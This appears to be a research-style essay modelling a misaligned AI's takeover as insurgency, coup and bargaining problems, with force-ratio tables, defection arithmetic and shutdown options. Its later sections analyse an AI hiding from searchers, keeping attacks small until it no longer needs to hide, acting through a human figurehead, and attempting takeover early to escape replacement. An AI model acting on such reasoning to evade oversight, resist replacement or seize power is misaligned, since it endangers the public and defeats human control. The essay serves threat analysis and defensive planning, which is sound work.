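They had no reliable data to test the model. Writing in June 2011, they expected a long stalemate in Libya unless foreign forces helped attack the regions loyal to Muammar Gaddafi. The rebels took Tripoli that August with NATO air support. The model allows for that outcome but was little use for forecasting it. Schaffer (1968), in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, had already warned that his extension of this kind of model couldn't predict how an insurgency would end.

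### Unequal stakes

These models explain how guerrillas avoid destruction. Mack asked why the stronger side gives up, even though the guerrillas can't invade its homeland and most of its army remains. At the peak of the ground war, American troops in Vietnam were about a quarter of 1% of the US population. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved 3% of French forces in Indochina.

Mack argues that the weaker side can win because it has more at stake. People under occupation are fighting for survival, so the war comes before everything else. For the foreign power, the war competes for money and soldiers with projects that other politicians prefer. As the foreign power loses more soldiers and money without winning, opposition at home grows until its government has to withdraw. The insurgents need only survive and keep inflicting these losses. In Algeria, France destroyed the rebel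 network in the capital in 1957 but still left the country within about five years, partly because its use of torture had turned French opinion against the war.

*Confronting Entrenched Insurgents* (Kress, Kaplan and Szechtman, 2010) includes a calculation, summarised by Kress, that shows how stakes can change the force an attacker needs. Suppose a government needs 1,000 soldiers to beat insurgents who will otherwise kill 200 civilians. If it values soldiers' and civilians' lives equally, it should attack only with more than 2,600 soldiers, because a smaller force would lose more than 200 soldiers. If the insurgents would kill 1,000 civilians, any force large enough to win is worth sending.

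Mack also discussed cases where the stronger side didn't leave. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, because it thought its own security depended on controlling them. White settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa had no other home to return to, so Mack expected them to fight with almost no restraint. White rule lasted until 1980 in Rhodesia and 1994 in South Africa.

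His forecasts were only partly accurate. Soon after he completed the article's main text, a coup in Portugal led the country to begin withdrawing from Africa, which suggests that a dictatorship can also lose the will to fight. He also expected the campaign for British withdrawal from Northern Ireland to grow stronger, but Britain stayed.

### Mismatched strategies

Unequal stakes can't explain why weak sides have won more often over time, or why some of these wars end in weeks and others last for years. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A *direct* strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by beating its army. An *indirect* strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. For the weaker side that means guerrilla war, and for the stronger side it means what he calls barbarism, the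 systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly through attacks on civilians. When both sides use the same kind of strategy, the stronger side should win quickly. When they use different kinds, the weaker side avoids the stronger side's main advantage, the war drags on, and political pressure builds as Mack described.

He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces, halved the stronger side's total to allow for its other commitments, and kept only the wars in which that side was still at least five times as powerful as the other. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which they differed. Wars with differing approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for those with matching approaches.

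The ratio of five to one is less lopsided than it sounds. Because power is calculated by multiplying population and army size, a country with 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times its army would qualify. The United States' ratio of about 50 to one against North Vietnam comes from advantages of roughly ten to one in both population and army size.

The 63% figure is also fragile because it comes from few wars. Judging from Arreguín-Toft's figures for each half-century, strategies differed in only about 22 of some 170 wars, and the weaker side won about 14 of those. It won about 35 of the wars in which strategies matched, because there were far more of them. Most of the weaker side's victories came in wars that it should have lost under his theory. He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so in some of these "victories" the weaker side only survived.

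One of his coding rules makes the result partly circular. It counts a bombing campaign that killed civilians as barbarism if the campaign continued after damage reports had cast doubt on whether it was working. His theory treats barbarism against a conventional defence as a mismatch and predicts that the stronger side will lose, so the campaigns that fit the theory were selected partly because they seemed to be failing. The association between mismatched strategies and long wars is plausible, but I would not use 63% as a probability for any new conflict.

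### Is 20 per 1,000 enough?

Military planners also have a rule of thumb for these wars, which is a minimum of about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. In 1995, James Quinlivan of RAND pointed out that the British had needed about that many in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The US Army and Marine Corps adopted the figure in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual as a commonly cited minimum, but warned that it depended on the situation. The rule is based on the number of inhabitants rather than insurgents because the troops' main job is to protect and watch the population.

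Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), a later statistical study of 171 campaigns since the First World War, found that governments with more troops per inhabitant tended to do better. It found no sign of a threshold at 20 or any other density. The link between troop density and success is also hard to interpret, because governments send more troops to wars that are going badly, which would make troop numbers look less useful than they are. Deitchman had noticed in 1962 that governments that beat guerrillas usually had a very large numerical advantage, and he thought winning with less would be extremely difficult.

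At 20 per 1,000 people, occupying the whole world would take about 165 million soldiers, police or robots. Karnofsky's several hundred million AI copies would exceed that number, but they couldn't patrol streets without bodies. They could still watch cameras and read messages, which might reduce the number of patrols an occupier needed.

### A hidden AI as the insurgent

An undiscovered misaligned AI could have the guerrillas' main advantage. Its copies might run on ordinary office computers and watch the people searching for them, while the searchers had to check huge numbers of clean machines. If one computer in 10,000 hosted a copy, searchers chose machines at random, and each searcher was as effective as a copy, defenders would need about 141 searchers per copy to break even under Deitchman's formula. If good detection tools guided a tenth of the searches, they would need only about three.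 Better detection could therefore help defenders far more than extra staff.

Searchers can also wipe every computer in a building and restore each one from a clean backup, without knowing which ones were infected. This interrupts work and costs money but kills nobody, and an army in a town has no equivalent option.

Hiding also limits how many copies of itself an AI can run. A few copies can run unnoticed, but hundreds of millions need data centres full of chips, and the owners of those data centres would see how much electricity they used. An AI running that many copies would have to persuade the owners that it was working for them, so it would depend more on trust than on concealment.

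Even a well-hidden AI would eventually have to come into the open, because takeover means lasting control and, as Arreguín-Toft points out, guerrillas can't hold territory. North Vietnam had guerrillas, but its regular army captured Saigon in 1975, using tanks. Guerrilla methods might let an AI survive long enough to build up its strength, but it would still need that strength to take over.

People fighting an AI couldn't end the conflict by going home, as the French and Americans did. In Mack's terms, they would be more like the settlers, with everything at stake. But his argument depends on the danger people perceive. If the AI seemed like an expensive nuisance, companies might object to switching off their computers, and governments might argue over who should pay. The AI would therefore have a reason to keep its attacks small until it no longer needed to hide.

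### People as the insurgents

Humans would become the weaker side if an AI had taken the main governments, armies and data centres. Arreguín-Toft says guerrillas need a sanctuary, such as mountains or a friendly country across the border, and a population that supplies food, information and recruits. He adds that guerrilla war becomes extremely harmful to the side waging it if the enemy shows no restraint, because the fighters have to leave their homes and families under the enemy's control.

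An AI could weaken all of these. Drones and cameras would let it aim a larger share of its fire at targets it has located, which would remove most of the value of hiding. If the AI controlled the whole world, there would be no friendly country to retreat to. People would have the advantages of living almost everywhere and not needing computers to resist, but they would need food.

The stronger side's restraint matters most. Arreguín-Toft reports that US defence secretary Robert McNamara concluded in 1967 that forcing North Vietnam to its breaking point would have meant something close to genocide. The United States had the weapons to do this but did not. When stronger sides have been less restrained, guerrillas have often lost. Russia defeated the Murids of the Caucasus in 1859 after cutting down the forests that hid them. In the South African War of 1899–1902, Boer commanders chose to continue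 as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost.

Arreguín-Toft argues that brutal methods can win a war but fail to produce lasting political control. In Algeria, his main example, brutality increased both Algerian resistance and French opposition to the war. But those effects depend on voters at home and on subjects whose cooperation the occupier wants. An AI might have no voters, and its computers would be in the territory it was fighting over, so it might have nowhere to retreat to. If so, the high success rate of modern insurgents is weak evidence about people's chances against it, and Hungary in 1956 would be a closer comparison than Vietnam.

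Mack argues that governments leave wars not only out of sympathy but also because the wars use resources they want for something else. An AI with other goals could face the same choice. If holding a mountainous region took more resources than the region was worth, the AI might leave the people there alone or offer them a deal. That would save lives, but it wouldn't reverse the takeover unless those people could later threaten something the AI needed.

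### What a dependent AI could not afford to destroy

An AI that still depended on human labour would harm itself by attacking people, as O'Keefe argued. Killing resisters would harm the AI if it also killed workers it relied on, or the people who supplied those workers with food, medicine and transport.

Kress and MacKay (2025), in *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, study a war in which the stronger side loses few fighters, using Gaza as their example. In their model, a share β of the stronger side's attacks hits militants accurately, and the rest falls at random on the whole population. The number of civilians killed for each militant depends on how accurate the attacks are. The strength of the attacking force affects how long the killing takes, but not this ratio.

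Suppose 2% of people are resisting. If a third of an AI's attacks were accurate, it would kill about 4% of everyone else by the time it had killed the last resister. If only a tenth were accurate, it would kill about 17%. A power grid that needed at least 90 of its 100 trained operators would probably keep running in the first case and fail in the second. So the AI's dependence on human labour protects people less as its surveillance improves, and it gives little protection to those whose work the AI doesn't need.

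Workers could also resist without weapons, by going on strike or damaging equipment they can already access. An AI that couldn't replace them might have to bargain. But occupiers have often used threats and pay to make people work. Mack notes that most people in Nazi-occupied Europe thought surrender was better than resistance until Germany seemed to be losing. If workers behaved the same way, an AI that looked certain to win could keep them at work while it built robots to replace them. To use their leverage, the workers would have to stop work before those robots were ready.

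## Taking power without a battle: coups, dependence on AI, and shutdown

Using a force ratio means assuming that we know which side each unit is on. That is hard to say of workers who keep a power station running for an AI they oppose, and even harder to say of soldiers during a coup. Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who maintain a list of coups, define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state to remove its leader. The plotters may command only a small part of the army, and the result depends on what the rest of the soldiers do, even though they belong to the government on paper. If AI systems ran part of an army, the army's strength on paper could be equally misleading.

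### Why small groups can take a state

Coup attempts succeed about half the time. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. According to Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and therefore acts on beliefs about them. He rejects the views that the stronger force wins, as in a battle, and that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

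Consider one officer's choice. He thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. If he joins and it fails, he suffers a loss C, perhaps prison or execution. If he stays loyal and it succeeds, he suffers a loss G, perhaps dismissal. Joining has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and staying loyal has an expected cost of pG, so he does better to join when:

p > C / (C + G)

If C is three times G, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 75% chance of succeeding. Neither side's firepower appears in the formula, so it affects his decision only if it changes his estimate of that chance. A false broadcast can also change his estimate.

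A coup's outcome can depend on small differences in how many units each commander needs to see rebelling before he joins. In a hypothetical army of 100 units, ten start a coup. One of the other commanders will join once he sees ten units rebelling, another once he sees eleven, and so on up to 99. Each commander who joins prompts the next, until the whole army has joined. But if the commander who was waiting for ten waits for eleven instead, nobody joins and ten units face 90, even though the starting force ratio is the same.

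Singh's interviews in Ghana support his account. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They thought about their own interests and their soldiers' safety, and backed whichever side seemed more likely to win. This would also explain why coups are rarely bloody. Officers told Singh that they didn't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*). *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) finds that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often.

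Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and it means bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has changed sides. Defenders can bluff too. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, called off an attack on the parliament, and soon lost.

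Control of the news isn't always enough, though. Turkish rebels seized a major television station in 2016, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach thinks Singh also underrates ideology and civilian authority. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers seemed to lean towards the rebels until the emperor, whose authority even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so his theory may work less well where officers share a stronger loyalty than Ghana's did.

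An AI would have trouble with this, since few officers would accept orders that a machine gave in its own name. It might do better to act through a person whose authority they already recognise, much as Pizarro ruled through captive and puppet Inca emperors.

### People who use AI and AI that acts for itself

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about people who use AI to take power, such as a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI could remove that check. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. An executive could make one generation of AI secretly loyal to them and have it pass that loyalty on to later ones, until armies and governments were using systems that served the executive. A few people could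 also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

If an army already used autonomous weapons widely, plotters could command them directly, activate a loyalty hidden in their software, or hack them. If it didn't, plotters might use AI and robots to design and build their own weapons in secret. The plotters wouldn't need to match the whole army. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

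A misaligned AI could use several of these methods for its own ends, but it would lack the authority of a president, whose first illegal order may look legal because people are used to obeying presidents. In another way, the AI would be harder to catch. An executive who plants a hidden loyalty has to hide the work from staff and auditors, but a misaligned goal can arise during training without anyone planting it, so there would be no human plotter for investigators to find.

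A coup by people could also lead to one by AI. Forethought suggests that plotters might rely on AI systems without realising they were misaligned. The coup could succeed for a time, until the AI took power from the plotters. By then, the plotters might have replaced most of the soldiers and officials who could have resisted. The AI would need far less strength to remove a small group at the top than to defeat the whole society.

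Forethought's scenarios are invented and assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power. They are mainly useful for identifying where an army or government could lose control of its own forces.

### When the defenders' own systems change sides

To see how much defection matters, let A be the attackers' strength and D the defenders', measured in the same unit. If AI runs a share *f* of the defenders' strength and all of it changes sides, the attackers gain fD and the defenders keep (1 − f)D. The new force ratio is:

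(A + fD) / ((1 − f)D)

Suppose the attackers start with a tenth of the defenders' strength. If half the defenders' strength defects to them, the attackers lead by 1.2 to 1 (0.6 against 0.5). To reach 3 to 1, they need 72.5% to defect.

The table gives other cases. The edge in the third column is how much more effective than a remaining defender the average attacking unit must be for the attackers to break even under Lanchester's square law. The last column shows the force ratio if the same systems stop working but don't join the attack.

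| Share of defenders' strength affected | Force ratio if it defects | Edge needed after defection | Force ratio if it only stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 4.6 | 0.13 |
| 45% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 72.5% | 3.00 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

The first defections reduce the required edge most. When a tenth of the defenders' strength changes sides, the attacking force doubles and the edge it needs falls from 100 to about 20. If 45% changes sides, the attackers need no edge.

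The attacker's strength has little effect on how much of the defenders' strength must defect. An attacker with a tenth of the defenders' strength reaches parity when 45% of it defects, and one with a hundredth reaches parity at 49.5%. If defenders rely heavily on AI, knowing which of their systems would stay loyal may therefore matter more than knowing how many computers the attacker has.

Systems that stop working do defenders much less harm than systems that change sides. Defenders therefore have a reason to switch off AI they distrust, even if this weakens them a lot. If half their strength depends on suspect systems, turning all of them off leaves the defenders five times as strong as the attackers. If they leave the systems on and all of them change sides, the attackers will be 1.2 times as strong as the defenders. But the defenders have to act before the systems change sides, and they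 might switch off loyal ones.

Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers. Suppose AI runs 60% of an army's strength. If one developer supplies all of it and its systems defect, the attackers have an advantage of 1.75 to 1. If four developers supply equal shares and one developer's systems defect, the ratio falls to 0.29 to 1. That protection would disappear if all four relied on the same AI to design their weapons and it left the same flaw in each. Forethought thinks this could happen if one developer were far ahead of the rest.

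### How far armies already depend on AI

The value of *f* should include only strength that an AI could turn against its owners. Forethought judged in April 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or common enough for a hacker to use them in a coup.

AI can still be important to an army that keeps people in charge of its weapons. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes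 the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

If people must approve every strike, a misaligned AI in such a system can't fire the weapons itself. It could hide targets or suggest false ones, which would make the army less effective without giving its weapons to the attackers. That is closer to the last column of the table than to a defection. But a thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so human approval may be a weak safeguard unless many people check targets in parallel.

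Advice could matter more than weapons if a coup depends on what officers expect. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army uses the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An officer who would join a coup with a 75% chance of success might at first have given this one 10%. If the adviser convinces him and his colleagues that the chance is 90%, they all join, and the claim becomes true. Likewise, Singh found that coups by senior generals succeed more often than those by junior officers, which he attributes to the generals' influence over what other officers believe.

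### Cutting off power and networks

People would still have some control over what an AI needs to run. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists these needs as data centres, networks, power, robots and factories. An AI would need all five to operate globally, but might survive in a single region with fewer.

People can stop an AI that runs in one known data centre by cutting the power, but it is harder to know in time that they should. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger.

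RAND tested how officials might handle a late discovery. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the others were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking control of factories.

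The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. An AI that made its attack look like China's could therefore set two of its strongest opponents against each other, even if both kept control of all their machines.

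In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected machines and protect critical infrastructure. They thought the government was poorly equipped to do this and didn't know which systems to disconnect first. They asked for a plan, backup systems and means of communication that the AI couldn't compromise. Some responses, such as isolating data centres that might be infected, made sense whoever was to blame.

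The exercise can't show whether a shutdown would work, because its designers decided beforehand how far the AI had spread and how little the players could do about it. One of the designers examined the question of shutdown separately in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and could survive without human maintenance.

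The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, many computers might survive, because buildings weaken the pulse, and metal walls without windows reduce it tenfold. The attack could also destroy power grids that people needed more than the AI did, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

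Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Defenders could shut down the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But stored records would keep most addresses working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly. The large companies that carry traffic between networks could also withdraw their routes, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. But many of those companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes through systems it controlled.

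Physical disconnection is harder still. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private cables would remain. Any of these shutdowns could interrupt banking, traffic control and the systems that run power and water supplies. A shutdown would also contain the AI without destroying it, so people would have to find the remaining copies without using the internet.

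Vermeer considers specialised AI more promising, though speculative. Defenders could release programs that copy themselves onto infected computers and use up the processing power, or programs that search for the rogue AI and delete it. They could support the search programs with whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But a program with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control, and the restrictions needed to prevent that might cause it to lose.

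These are last resorts. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, but thinks they would probably be better when people know where the targets are. So physical control helps defenders most early on, and less as the AI spreads. Even a successful power cut may not end the threat. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could leave dormant copies on other devices that restart after people relax their controls.

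Preparation could make a shutdown a more credible threat. A government with backup power and reserves of food and medicine would suffer less from switching systems off, so its leaders would be more willing to order it. Gruetzemacher expects this to deter an AI that was weighing its chances.

### The edge at which an AI would try

An AI may have good reason to attempt a takeover that will probably fail. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model of war to people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. The two sides are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the AI wins the rest with probability *p*. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people.

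If war would destroy a fraction d of the resources, the two sides' expected shares from fighting add up to 1 − d. Both could therefore always do better by making a deal and dividing what the war would have destroyed. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each side expects 40% of the original total from fighting. Both would prefer any settlement that gave the AI between 40% and 60% to going to war.

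If no deal is available and the AI's present share is *q*, it does better to attack when:

p > q / (1 − d)

With *d* at a fifth, an AI that has 40% of the resources would try to take power only if it had a better than even chance of winning. One that has 4% would need only a 5% chance, and one that has nothing would try at any odds. Under Tullock's contest formula, an AI with equal numbers has a 5% chance if each of its units is a nineteenth as effective as a defending unit, and a 90% chance if each is nine times as effective. An AI could therefore try with a small fraction of the edge it would need to win reliably.

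Capozza makes a similar argument about coups. Plotters act once their prospects justify the risk of being executed, so a success rate near one-half reflects the odds they will accept, not the strength of the governments they attack. We can infer little from that rate about how often an AI would succeed. An AI with less to lose than human plotters would accept worse odds and fail more often.

An AI that expects its developer to replace it may have very little to lose. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a misaligned AI in this position. The AI could protect its goals by designing its own successor, but it would first have to work out in secret how to give another AI those goals. If that seems too risky, it may decide to escape early.

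Suppose such a system has a 5% chance of taking over if it tries now and a 90% chance if it tries in a year. If it has an 80% chance of lasting the year with its goals intact, waiting gives it a 72% chance overall. If it has only a 5% chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it a 4.5% chance, so it does slightly better to try now. Faster replacement could therefore lead a system to try sooner, with a lower chance of success.

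This reasoning applies only to an AI that cares about what happens after it is replaced and would rather gamble than accept replacement. Escape is a smaller step than takeover, and an escaped AI might prefer to bargain. People could make a gamble less attractive by offering a deal. If the AI expected to get a fifth of what it wanted without a fight, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, it would need at least a 25% chance of winning for war to be worthwhile.

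Goldstein argues that such deals might fail, in part because the two sides may disagree about who would win. There has never been a war between people and AI, and tests of AI ability don't translate into odds of victory. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects fighting to bring it 56% of the original resources on average. No division of the resources can give both sides that much.

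A deal can fail even when both sides agree on the odds, because the balance of power may be about to change. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year, after the AI improves. Resources are worth 1 each year. A war would destroy a fifth of them in the year it is fought, and a war this year would also destroy a fifth of next year's. If people fight now, they expect 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI could let them have everything this year, but next year it would expect 0.72 from fighting, so it would leave them at most 0.28. Waiting therefore gets them at most 1.28. The AI could promise more, but people couldn't hold it to the promise. People then have a reason to attack first, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack before they do.

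An off switch creates the same problem. Goldstein points out that an agreement to install one is an agreement to weaken the AI, which makes compromise unusually difficult. A working switch would lower the AI's chance of winning, so if the AI learned of the plan before the switch was ready, it might act at once.

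## Putting numbers in: a worked estimate of the edge required

In Goldstein's model, an AI's willingness to attack depends on its chance of winning, which depends on how its capability edge compares with the edge it needs to break even. Lanchester's equations give the break-even edge if we know the numbers on each side, the defender's advantage, whether the defenders fight together, and which of his laws applies. The calculation here is an illustration, not a forecast. Researchers have estimated some of its inputs, but others are guesses, and changing the guesses can move the answer from 900 to less than one.

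### How many copies could run

Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, gets his figure of several hundred million copies by dividing the computation used to train the first human-level AI by the computation needed to run one copy. He assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. If training took three months rather than a year, the chips used for it could run four times as many copies at once.

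He was guessing in 2022 about an AI built around 2036. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate of the forecast he relied on. Using the central estimate would cut the number of copies to about 30 million.

An estimate based on existing hardware also gives a smaller number of copies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counted computing power equal to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Figures in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* imply that each H100 performs about 2.4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. An AI that controlled the equivalent of 15 million H100s could run about 36 million copies if each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes.

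Another method starts from how many tokens chips can produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) covers 3.4 million of Nvidia's newer chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running Kimi K2.6, an open model close to the level GPT-5 reached in August 2025, these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to read for each request. If each copy produces 35 tokens a second, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million copies, or about 170 million with requests of the length typical for coding agents.

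Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. Using today's most capable models, these agents could match the weekly working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so this is roughly 33 to 170 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an AI could choose between more copies and more capable ones.

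These estimates show what the chips could support. The number of agents in use can be much smaller. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) puts China's total at 4.95 million in 2026. A misaligned AI also wouldn't control every chip by default. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading companies. If a misaligned AI ran on a tenth of the chips and loyal systems of the same kind ran on the rest, the loyal copies would outnumber the misaligned ones nine to one.

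### How fast copies work

Epoch AI uses an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. By that measure, a copy producing 35 tokens a second thinks about four times as fast as a person. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens a second, that would take between 48 minutes and eight hours. So the copy could be anywhere from four times as fast as a person to one-eighth as fast, depending on how many tokens it needs to do the same work.

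This is one reason for the wide range in Epoch's estimate of how many human workers OpenAI's systems could match in 2025, on tasks the systems could do at all. The central figure was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Newer models may need a different number of tokens for the same work.

The faster an AI runs its copies, the fewer it can also run on the same chips. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions to measure how many agents a set of chips can serve at 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second each. Adding agents raises the total output but slows each one down. At 20 tokens a second, Nvidia's GB300 system served 91,507 agents per megawatt, according to the news site Forkast. An AI with ten megawatts of such chips could therefore run about 900,000 copies at 20 tokens a second, but fewer at 180.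 Multiplying the largest number of copies by the highest speed would overstate the AI's strength.

### A copy that thinks is not a unit that fights

Lanchester's equations count units that can destroy enemy units and that the enemy can destroy. A copy in a data centre can attack a computer network directly, but to fight a soldier it needs a drone, a robot or a person to act for it. The number of fighting units is then the smaller of two quantities:

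fighting units = min(copies × machines per copy, machines available)

Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026), an opinion article by James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College, gives some figures for this formula. Ukraine produces eight million drones a year and aims to double that. The US military research agency DARPA found that one person could control 110 drones 97% of the time, and China has announced 200 per person. At 110 drones each, about 73,000 controllers could fly Ukraine's annual output at once.

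Suppose a misaligned AI has 30 million copies and gets hold of one million drones. If each copy can control as many drones as a person can, about 9,100 copies could fly them all. Doubling the copies to 60 million would still leave the AI with one million fighting units. The extra copies could help in other ways, such as by planning attacks, hacking or designing factories, but factories take time to build.

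Even one million drones may be too high. Many small drones explode on their targets, so a year's production doesn't all exist at the same time. Eight million a year is about 22,000 a day, which belongs in Lanchester's equations as part of the rate at which a side replaces its losses.

Human helpers are harder to count. Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit people through payment, threats, deception or promises of good treatment after a takeover. He also imagines people manufacturing robots without knowing that the AIs can take them over. But a helper who rents a server adds to the AI's resources without adding a fighting unit, so counting every recruit as a soldier would overstate the AI's strength in the force ratio.

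How much an attacker gains from thinking faster depends on how much of each attack's duration is spent thinking. Lacey writes that the US military's Maven system made targeting five times as fast, and that adding Claude made it another ten times as fast. Suppose an attack used to take an hour, half to choose the target and half to fly there. Choosing the target 50 times as fast would cut the total to about 31 minutes and almost double the attack rate. If choosing the target had taken 59 of the 60 minutes, the rate would rise about 27-fold.

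The edge is the ratio of the attackers' kill rate to the defenders', so it also depends on the defenders' own rules. If waiting for human approval cut the defenders' kill rate to a tenth of what it was, the attackers' edge would grow tenfold without any improvement in their AI. Lacey argues that an army that slows its AI down so that people can intervene will lose to one that doesn't, though he supports this with a scenario rather than an experiment.

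### The required edge

Let A be the number of fighting units on the AI side, D the number of defenders, and *n* the number of equal parts in which the defenders fight, one after another. The edge the AI side needs to break even is:

square law: b × (D/A)² / n

linear law: b × D/A

Here *b* is the defender's advantage from position, and it is 1 if there is none. If attackers need three-to-one odds to break even, *b* is 9 under the square law and 3 under the linear law. The edge in the table compares an attacking unit with a defending unit when both are in the open, so an edge of 1 means that they are equally effective there.

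| AI side to defenders | Square law, 3:1 advantage | Square law, no advantage | Square law, 3:1 advantage, ten parts | Square law, no advantage, ten parts | Linear law, 3:1 advantage | Linear law, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 900 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 to 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 to 10, then half the defenders' strength defects | 6.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

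In the least favourable case, an AI side outnumbered ten to one needs units with 900 times a defender's kill rate, which is a hundred times the limit that RAND's analysts suggested. With equal numbers and everything else unchanged, its units need exactly nine times a defender's kill rate, which equals that limit. An AI side that outnumbers the defenders ten to one could win with units much worse than theirs.

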